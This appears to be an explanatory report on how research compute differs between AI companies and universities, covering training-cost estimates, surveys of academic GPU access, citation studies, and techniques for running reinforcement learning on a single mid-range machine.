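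For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu used the models released in a period starting one quarter later, because a company pays for the research before the release. They took the FLOP counts for the models from Epoch AI's database, some of which are estimates. They converted FLOP into dollars with the formula above, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. To see how the uncertainties combined, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts.

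The results are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One of its video models, Hailuo 02, may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% estimate is probably too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only fees for outside computing services and omits research on its own hardware, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

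The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, since jobs fail and machines wait between tests, so final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The estimates combine pre-training with RL, so although they show that final runs are a minority of research spending at three companies, they don't give the ratio for RL alone. In one published RL study with a comparable pattern, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, and their largest single run took 100,000.

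SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* argues that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the GPU cost of the pre-training run. The firm estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, and notes that one new component of the model took a team several months to develop. The hardware estimate includes chips used for every project, so it is not the cost of one model either.

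Denain and Wu suggest that a company that follows others might avoid part of this search by reading publications, analysing a competitor's model or training on that model's output, and then spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation. Its share is the highest of the three, and Anthropic says it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

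### Cheaper runs and expensive research

Kaplan's December 2026 article could be read as evidence that compute matters less than these totals suggest. According to 机器之心, Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that a model's total training compute has become a much poorer guide to its ability than its pre-training loss. Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run.

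Anthropic also says that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Nesov, for example, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but lowered the guess to about 25,000 H100s' worth in a LessWrong reply after McCandlish's statement. Such estimates depend on assumptions about model size, number format and chip utilisation, and an error in any one of them can change the answer severalfold.

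The speed of algorithmic progress is also hard to measure. Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. After a year of progress, R1-Zero's 101,376 GPU-hours would fall to about 92,000 at the low end of that range and about 340 at the high end, and most universities could afford only the smaller amount.

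But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and RL. Barnett similarly argues that work on algorithms requires compute, because researchers must run experiments to develop and validate them. The company that finds a better algorithm pays for those experiments, and the algorithm then makes the next training run cheaper for everyone who knows about it.

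Cheaper training runs have not reduced Anthropic's total spending on compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. By the company's estimate, most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The research and development share was therefore more than $4.45 billion, enough to pay for about 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the H800 price calculated above. Most of the Claude models released that year needed less than one such run each. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

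How much faster the extra compute makes research is a matter of estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below 50% after counting the compute that the company added to make use of its faster researchers. The argument uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

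progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With these exponents, a group with the same labour and a hundredth of the compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed, since 100^0.45 is roughly 8. Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation, but the factor of eight does. The equation also leaves out any minimum size for an experiment, whereas a group whose only server cannot hold a model of 671 billion weights has to run RL on a smaller model.

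## How large is the gap between companies and universities?

The size of the gap depends on which organisations one compares. Anthropic spent at least $4.45 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, enough to run about half a million H800 chips day and night for those six months at $2 per GPU-hour. A typical university researcher can use about four GPUs at a time. But few companies spend as much as Anthropic, and estimates from studies of ordinary research papers range from companies being five times ahead of universities in computing power to the two being roughly level.

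### Who builds the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable machine-learning models. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or ranked among the most cited work of its period. The study excluded models whose only distinction was wide use, because companies can reach large numbers of users more easily. Among the quarter of models with the most training compute for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working without academic partners produced around 81% in 2022.

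The measure ranks each model against others from the same period, so a university could drop out of the top quarter without reducing its own use of compute. Training compute doubled every six months on average from the early 2010s. At that rate, a project needs about a thousand times as much compute to hold the same rank five years later.

The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do in pre-training. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest such model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, relied on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

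The more recent *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities together produced five, other organisations two and universities alone one. The largest producers were OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. These shares cover all notable models, so they are not directly comparable with the 10% figure, which covers only the most compute-heavy quarter. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, and one way for a model to qualify is to set a new record, which favours developers who can afford large training runs.

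Universities still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, leaving out papers with unknown affiliations. Industry's share of the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. The six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of that year's top 100. Companies may also be publishing less of their best work without doing less of it. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and made it open source for four.

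Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar difference in openness at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They examined how the release of code varied with the share of authors who worked in industry across 94 papers that presented new models. They estimate that academic teams publish their code about 81% of the time and company teams about 49%. The sample is small, but the difference is relevant to their argument that the compute gap weakens outside scrutiny of AI.

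### The hardware behind ordinary papers

Most research does not involve training a notable model. To compare more typical projects, Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware behind 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. On average, teams with industry authors reported hardware with five times the peak speed of other teams' hardware. Around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while some had about the same as a university group.

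Peak speed measures how fast a machine could run, but not how long a team used it. There is less evidence on total training compute, because a random sample of 519 papers yielded estimates for only 109 models. The comparison also groups RL with graph networks and methodological papers, so it has no separate figure for RL.

For RL, the study uses a cruder measure based on the words in abstracts. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, which together had about 1.2 million publications. Between 2012 and 2021, these terms grew by 33.0% in industry abstracts and 17.8% in academic ones. The difference was especially large in RL, robotics, transfer learning and language processing. But the list also includes everyday words such as "size", "memory" and "days", so the measure reflects what authors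 write about more closely than what they spend.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics directly what they had. In April 2024 they collected answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, most of them PhD students. The usual range was one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or weeks for the better equipped, and a typical researcher could use four. The most common chips were:

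| Chip | Type | Memory | Price in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | Desktop | 24 GB | $1,300 |
| Nvidia A6000 | Workstation | 48 GB | $4,800 |
| Nvidia A100 | Data centre | 80 GB | $19,000 |

Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chip at the time, and 85% had no budget for renting chips from a cloud provider. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

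Respondents' access to computing power varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected a national system that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s. The percentages are rough because Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and people who were unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to reply.

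A much larger study also arrived at four GPUs, but for companies and universities together. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

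Hao and colleagues found no strong difference between academic and industrial papers in the number of GPUs used. When they compared computing speed instead, most of the papers at the top of the range came from industry. This suggests that many company researchers use about as many chips as academics do, while a smaller group of company projects has far more computing power.

Their data are incomplete because only about 17% of the papers give the number of GPUs, so the team also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the published number with the author's own for 140 papers, and in 46% of them the author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed. Some of the extra GPUs ran experiments that the authors left out of the final version. Published figures tend to understate the hardware that a project needs, for both companies and universities.

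### A 100,000-GPU-hour run on university hardware

The largest single run in the RL study by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The time that a university would need for such a run is:

days = 100,000 / (number of GPUs × 24)

| Hardware | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic researcher | 4 | 2.9 years |
| Upper end of the usual academic range | 8 | 1.4 years |
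| Limit for one user at Harvard's Kempner Institute | 16 | 260 days |
| Limit for one account at the Kempner Institute | 96 | 43 days |
| Princeton's H100 purchase | 300 | 14 days |
| UT Austin's H100 purchase | 600 | 7 days |
| Whole Kempner cluster | 1,144 | just under 4 days |

The Princeton and Texas figures come from Stanford HAI (2024), and the Kempner figures from The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The calculation treats all chips as equal and the work as perfectly divisible among them. In practice, the run by Khatri and colleagues would take longer than calculated on any of these machines, because it used GB200s, which are faster than H100s. The four-GPU case may be impossible at any speed, because four A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what R1-Zero needs for its weights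 alone.

Few academics could keep four GPUs for 2.9 years. Four GPUs for a week provide 672 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the run. The full study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would take over 11 years on four GPUs or about two weeks on the whole Kempner cluster.

Kempner is one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, and its 1,144 chips include 424 H200s and 384 H100s. A run of this size fits on it only if no one else is using it. The standard rules limit a single account to 96 GPUs, which could finish the run in about six weeks if all of them were available throughout. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs at Harvard was "essentially infinite". The university is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, which Sabatini estimates would roughly double its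 AI computing capacity. Anthropic spent about $25 million a day on research compute in the first half of 2026.

### How much of the divide is due to compute?

These figures show that companies have more compute and build more of the large models. But companies also have more money and more engineers, pay higher salaries, and choose different problems, so the figures do not show that compute explains the rest of the divide.

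Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to establish how the deep-learning boom affected who publishes AI research. The boom began when a neural network trained on GPUs won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Few researchers had expected this, so Ahmed and Wahed could treat it as a natural experiment. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, with conferences outside AI as the comparison, to estimate how many papers each type of organisation would have published at AI conferences without the boom.

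| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the firms, so on this evidence the gap is as much between rich and poor institutions as between companies and universities. Firms also collaborated mainly with elite universities, which gave those universities a way to use company hardware and data.

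The comparison is good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because deep learning also raised the value of large datasets and trained specialists. Ahmed and Wahed link the change to compute by analysing the text of papers, and find that large firms publish more on deep learning than universities do. They attribute the divergence only partly to compute, and note that firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

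Lack of money is a more basic cause of the gap than lack of chips, since a university with money can buy them. An eight-GPU A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to own in 2024, compared with about $650,000 to rent from Amazon for five years, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Many groups cannot raise the lower sum, and research money is becoming more concentrated. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with PhD programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder, approved 19% of proposals in 2025, down from 26%.

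China provides some evidence that funding can close part of the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry, and that government-sponsored laboratories there offer exceptional funding and compute. Harvard's cluster is a smaller example. It is among the best academic hardware in the United States, and it grew out of a $500 million gift from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan.

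**Engineering staff.** Large clusters need people who can split a model across machines and repair a run when chips fail. Companies employ specialists for this, whereas a PhD student often works alone or in a small team. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training to estimate how long a language model with a billion weights would take to train on four A100s. Their estimate was 41 days with default settings, and 18 days on the same chips after testing combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques. A group that didn't know how to use these techniques would have needed more than twice the hardware to finish in the same time.

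Staff cannot make up for every shortage. In the survey, 41% of respondents had no support for running a job across several machines in their cluster, which limits them to jobs that fit on one machine. A Yale task force reported that $150 million of the Kempner gift to Harvard was for computing over 15 years, and Sabatini told The Harvard Crimson that this includes engineers' salaries.

**Pay.** *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over a similar period, the threshold for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia (in 2015 dollars), so the gap between the two thresholds grew about fivefold. Researchers who permanently moved to industry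 earned 63% more and wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

Pay could therefore explain part of the divide even if universities had all the chips they wanted. But the same data cannot separate the effect of pay from that of compute, because researchers moved mainly to large, established firms, which tend to offer both. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) gives clearer evidence on one part of the process by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Firms evidently compete with universities for people with proven research ability. The study estimates that such moves remove about 1,000 AI papers a year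 from public view.

**Choice of topic.** Academics may use less compute because they ask questions that need less. Besiroglu and colleagues accept this as one reason for the gap, since a small improvement to a well-studied method can be worth a lot to a company but offer little new science. But the compute available also influences which questions academics ask. Across the 25 subfields in the study, a 10% rise in compute-related words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academics alone, and the fall was 2.76% in language modelling. This correlation could arise because academics lost interest in these topics, because they could no longer afford the compute, or because so many companies arrived that the academic share shrank without anyone leaving.

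### What researchers say limits them

The most direct challenge to the compute explanation comes from a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Resource Democratization*, in 2024. The peer-reviewed version uses 410 complete responses, including 274 from academia and 120 from industry, and 123 partial ones. Eighty respondents worked on RL.

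The survey asked respondents about their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Researchers rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

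Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academic and industry respondents in the GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive project, though academics spent less money. Both groups were about equally worried about future access to compute. According to CSET, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which suggests that pay and other conditions matter more.

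The result conflicts less with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS than it seems to. The survey measures GPU-hours, which don't reflect a chip's speed, so it can miss a difference that appears in the NeurIPS comparison. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower GPUs. The survey also covers a wide range of AI research, so it provides little information about the few company teams that train the largest models.

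Some of the survey's answers still suggest that compute is a constraint. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. About 76% of all respondents had revised a project at least sometimes in the past two years because they lacked compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Concern rose with compute use and was greatest among the academics who used the most. These academics most resemble a university team that wants to do RL on large language models.

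Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such projects could fill several lifetimes. Such a researcher can truthfully report that compute is no obstacle, even if its price has already kept them out of part of the field. The survey can therefore show what limits the projects people choose, but not which projects they would choose with a thousand times more compute.

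The survey is also dated, since most of the answers come from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before RL on language models became a large expense. The sampling lists held about 31,000 addresses, so if all of them received the survey, fewer than 2% responded. The RL group had 80 people, which is too few for firm conclusions about RL researchers alone.

### More GPUs and more citations

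If compute determined who does important research, the papers with the most hardware should also have the most influence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested this in August 2026 on 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, published between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they calculated the capability of its largest set-up:

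capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

The median computing capability reported in papers rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equivalent to four A100 GPUs. Papers with industry authors reported more capability than others. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capability had 84–90% of the total, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards.

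Papers that used more powerful hardware were cited somewhat more. Of the papers in the top fifth by hardware capability, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, Chen and colleagues found that a paper with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding capability to the statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation between papers. With another standard way of ranking citations, the advantage shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

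The study shows that a well-cited paper in language processing does not need a large cluster. It does not show whether extra GPUs would have helped a given project, because groups with more hardware differ in other ways that the data do not capture. The measure also leaves out how long the chips ran. Two teams with eight A100s each count as equal even if one used them for an hour and the other for three months. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. A team that rents access to a company's language model may also report no hardware while depending on thousands of chips.

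Citations are also a poor measure of some of the work that compute makes possible. A company that trains a better model and publishes nothing gets no citations for it, and a replication that needs a lot of compute may attract few even if it exposes an error. All 13,921 papers had passed review at a leading conference, so the data leave out projects that failed review or never started. Hao and colleagues found higher acceptance rates among papers with more GPUs, but their 613 rejected and withdrawn papers came from a single conference.

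## How much of this research fits on one mid-range machine?

A few CPU cores and one consumer GPU, which an ordinary research group can own, are now often enough for a single training run in a video game or robot simulator. A full study, with many games and several seeds, can still take months on the same machine. Researchers have shortened individual runs by choosing faster simulators, using the CPU and GPU at the same time, moving the simulation onto the GPU, and starting from agents that others have already trained. Several groups have published their systems as baselines, with known scores against which others can test new ideas.

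### A plain simulator instead of a realistic one

Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, saved compute mainly through their choice of simulator. They wanted to study agents that explore, remember and plan from a first-person view, as a household robot must. The existing photo-realistic simulators of homes were slow. On one CPU core, AI2-THOR produced about 10 frames per second, Gibson about 50 and Habitat about 200. ViZDoom, which runs the 1993 shooting game Doom, produced more than 3,000. The team planned to shrink the images to 64 by 112 pixels anyway, which would have removed most of the realistic detail.

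They built four tasks in randomly generated mazes:

- In Labyrinth, the agent has to find the exit.
- In Find and Return, it has to find an object and go back to where it started.
- In Ordered K-Item, it has to collect several objects in a fixed order, and a wrong choice ends the attempt.
- In Two Color Correlation, it has to notice whether an object at the centre of the maze is red or green, and then collect only items of that colour.

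The agent trained on 256 mazes and was tested on 64 others. When it trained on only 16 or 64 mazes, it did well on those but worse on new ones.

The baseline runs on four CPU cores and a mid-range GPU of the time, such as an Nvidia GTX 1080. It learned from about 2,300 observations per second, so a run of 200 million observations took about 24 hours. The agent found the exit in 99.5% of unseen mazes at the smallest size and 79.8% at the largest. Find and Return was harder, and success fell from 95.1% to 52.9% as the mazes grew. In Ordered K-Item, the average score was 0.93 with two objects, 0.86 with four, 0.52 with six and 0.08 with eight.

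Beeching and colleagues offer the tasks where the baseline fails as targets for new methods, but they stopped every run at 200 million observations, before the agent had finished learning the harder versions. More compute might therefore have fixed some of the failures. The study's summary of results covers 48 runs (16 combinations of task and difficulty, with three seeds each), which would take about 48 days on one mid-range machine.

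### Keeping the CPU and GPU busy

A fast simulator helps only if the rest of the software keeps up. The computer has to simulate the game, choose the next action and update the network, and in the simplest design each job waits for the others. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) ran all three at once on one machine. Some processes only run the game, on the CPU. Another process gathers screens from many games, passes them through the network on the GPU in one batch and returns the actions. A separate process trains the network on completed records of play.

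A game process would still have to wait for its actions, so it holds several copies of the game in two groups. While the network chooses actions for one group, the process advances the other. It never has to wait if

k / 2 > t_choose / t_step, with the right-hand side rounded up

where k is the number of copies, t_choose the time the network takes to choose and t_step the time one game takes to advance. If choosing takes 3 milliseconds and a step takes 1, eight copies are enough.

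Sample Factory also avoids most of the overhead of moving data. Programs on separate machines have to pack their data and send it over a network, but processes on a single machine can share memory and pass each other only the data's location. At full speed the system produces more than a gigabyte of data per second, and packing it would have slowed training severely.

On a machine with a 36-core server CPU and one RTX 2080 Ti GPU, Petrenko and colleagues measured these speeds in frames per second:

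| System | Atari | Doom | DeepMind Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original IMPALA | 9,961 | 10,708 | 8,782 |
| Sample Factory | 135,893 | 146,551 | 42,149 |
| Simulator alone, random actions | 181,740 | 322,907 | 49,679 |

Sample Factory is fast enough to process a billion frames of Doom in less than two hours. In a direct comparison on two Doom tasks, it trained about four times as fast as SeedRL, a successor to IMPALA.

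A 36-core server CPU is not mid-range, and the largest experiments also used four GPUs. In one of them, eight agents learned to fight duels in Doom by playing each other for 2.5 billion frames each. The best agent won 78 and lost three of 100 matches against the best agent trained against the game's built-in opponents. Smaller experiments need less hardware. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Powerful AI Can Now Be Trained on a Single Computer* (2020), Petrenko started the project after he lost access to Intel's cluster at the end of an internship, and he has run some advanced experiments on a mid-range gaming laptop.

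In *Human-Level Control Without Server-Grade Hardware*, Daley and Amato (2021) sped up the deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's original Atari method, on a desktop with a four-core Intel i7 and a GTX 1080. DQN alternates between playing four steps and updating the network. The two cannot overlap, because choosing the next steps requires the updated weights.

DQN keeps an older copy of its network, which it uses to calculate training targets and refreshes every 10,000 steps. Daley and Amato let the player act with this older copy, so the CPU can play 10,000 steps while the GPU makes 2,500 updates, and the two then synchronise. They also ran several games in parallel and sent all the screens to the GPU together, instead of letting each game compete for it.

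| Version | Hours for 200 million frames |
|---|---|
| One game at a time | 25.1 |
| Eight parallel processes, neither change | 16.9 |
| Eight processes, batched screens | 14.6 |
| Eight processes, overlapped training | 11.7 |
| Eight processes, both changes | 9.0 |

About half of the saving therefore came from running games in parallel, which was already common. Daley and Amato timed short runs of Pong and multiplied the results by 50. They trained the fastest version in full on 49 games, once each. It reached at least 75% of the human score in 33 of them, compared with 29 for the original DQN, but with one run per game, the difference could be due to chance. At 9 hours per game, all 49 would take about 18 days on the desktop, down from 51 at the original speed.

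*Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already reported a DQN run of the same length in 8 hours, using one GPU and five CPU cores of a server with P100 data-centre chips. Daley and Amato came close to that speed on a chip made for gaming.

### Simulators on the GPU

Even with perfect overlap, four CPU cores limit how many games can run. Researchers can instead run the simulator on the GPU as well, so that screens and actions don't have to move between two chips and the GPU can advance thousands of copies at once. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019) did this for Atari games at Nvidia and generated up to 155 million frames an hour on one GPU.

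Robotics has gained the most, because physics simulation repeats the same calculations for every copy of the robot. Widely used simulators include Nvidia's Isaac Gym, Google's Brax, and MJX, a GPU version of the standard robotics simulator MuJoCo. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) reports that Isaac Gym is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as CPU simulators. In *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025), an RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming chip, ran 4,096 simulated underwater vehicles at once and produced good policies within minutes. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that training time for walking robots has fallen from days to minutes.

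A GPU needs a lot of parallel work before it beats a CPU. *ReForge* (2026) reports that one step of a video-streaming simulator takes about 3.4 milliseconds on a GPU, whether the step advances one copy of the simulator or 65,536. With one copy, the GPU runs 285 steps per second. It needs about 1,000 copies to match one CPU core and about 16,000 to match the whole CPU. A learning algorithm that uses only 64 parallel copies would gain no speed from running such a simulator on a GPU.

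Games with many special rules also run inefficiently on GPUs. A GPU works best when every copy of the game follows the same instructions, so a Pokémon battle simulator written for it calculates the effects of all 1,370 possible moves at every step and keeps only the result of the chosen one. For this reason PufferLib, an open-source library, mostly uses CPU simulators written in C, a fast, low-level language. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) argues that only some environments, such as those with heavy physics, are worth writing for a GPU. The library's 12 games each run at more than a million steps per second on one core, whereas the Atari game Breakout runs at about 1,200.

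Suarez reports that version 3.0 learned its version of Pong in 3 to 5 seconds and Breakout in 20 to 30 seconds on an RTX 5090. According to the current documentation from PufferAI, the company behind the library, a Breakout policy can be trained in under a second. These games are simplified versions of the Atari originals, so the times are not comparable with those for 200 million Atari frames. Neural MMO 3, a larger example, is an online-world game with hundreds to thousands of agents. Training for 640 billion steps took 80 hours on six RTX 4090s (480 GPU-hours). Suarez estimates this at roughly 12,000 years of play, more than a quarter of the Dota play OpenAI Five trained on, although a step of Dota takes far longer to simulate.

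Writing a fast simulator used to take months of specialist work. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had AI coding agents rewrite existing simulators for between $0.05 and about $6 each. The Pokémon simulator went from 681 training steps per second to 15.2 million on an RTX 5090. To check that the game was unchanged, they ran the old and new versions with identical random numbers and actions, then tested whether policies trained in one did equally well in the other.

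The speedup depends on how slow the original was. The agents made training on a Game Boy emulator only 1.5 times as fast, and their rewrite of a simulated running robot only matched the speed of MJX. Karten and colleagues also warn that a stronger policy might reach situations where the rewrite differs from the original in ways no one has noticed.

Once the simulator is fast enough, the network takes up most of the training time. The flight simulator in *FALCON-S* (2026) runs 19.5 million steps per second, so it simulates 150 million steps in about 8 seconds. Training for that many steps takes nearly five minutes, most of it spent updating the network.

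### Reusing earlier agents

All the methods so far make training from scratch faster. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed training from scratch less often. OpenAI had already done this by reusing its Dota agent's weights, but Agarwal and colleagues wanted a general method that would work even when the new agent had a different network or learning algorithm.

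The simplest way to reuse earlier training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing agent further. In one experiment, an old DQN agent was given a lower learning rate and a newer update rule, then trained for 20 million more frames. It matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million frames. The extra training took a few hours on a P100 GPU, whereas training from scratch took a week.

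Fine-tuning cannot change the network's design, so they also developed QDagger, in which a new agent (the student) learns from an old one (the teacher). Training minimises

student's prediction error + λ × difference between the student's and the teacher's choices

The student first learns from the teacher's recorded games and then plays for itself. The weight λ falls to zero during training, so the student can improve on the teacher. In a test on ten Atari games with three seeds each, the student had 10 million frames, a fortieth as many as the teacher, and beat the teacher in 75% of the runs. An agent trained from scratch on the same number of frames reached about 39% of the teacher's score.

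The method also worked on a more practical problem, steering high-altitude balloons by moving them up and down between winds. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a large distributed system. New agents trained for 10 to 12 hours on a single cloud TPU, with 64 simulators running in parallel. No agent trained from scratch matched the teacher, but one that learned from the teacher outperformed it. Training the teacher further worked best. Each agent's results are averaged over only two runs.

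These savings don't include the computation needed to train the teacher. A group that has to train its own saves nothing the first time, so the method widens access only if well-equipped laboratories release their trained agents, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Results also depend on the choice of teacher: two teachers with similar scores produced students with different scores, although the ranking of the learning methods stayed the same. Reproducing such a result from scratch could take more computation than ordinary training, because someone would have to recreate the teacher too.

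### Beyond The Rainbow

The strongest case for desktop research on Atari is Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), which Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. BTR keeps most of Rainbow's components and adds six improvements:

- A deeper image-processing network, which DeepMind introduced with IMPALA, replaces DQN's three layers.
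- Adaptive max pooling shrinks the output of the image layers to a 6-by-6 grid whatever the size of the screen. This removes 77% of the weights.
- Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which limits how far the layer can amplify a small change in the image.
- Implicit quantile networks predict the whole range of rewards that may follow an action. Rainbow did this too, but only within limits fixed in advance.
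- Munchausen RL adds a term to the reward that depends on how probable the agent considered its own action. This widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so the agent changes its mind less often.
- Vectorisation runs 64 games in parallel and makes one large update after each step of all 64. Rainbow made a small update after every four steps of a single game.

Of BTR's changes, running games in parallel saves the most time. Without it, training would take more than four times as long. Over 200 million frames, BTR makes 781,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million for Rainbow.

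On a desktop with an RTX 4090 and a fast Intel i9, BTR trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours, compared with 35 for Rainbow. With human performance set at 1, BTR's interquartile mean over 60 games was 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow, and it matched or beat human performance in 52 of them. The averages use each agent's best score at any point in training, a common practice that overstates the final agents' performance. BTR scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that an agent has to explore systematically to find any.

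Most of the improvement came from the deeper image network. On five games, Rainbow with only that network added scored 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the full BTR. Pooling and parallel games slightly lowered the score, but Clark and colleagues kept them because they made training practical with limited computing power.

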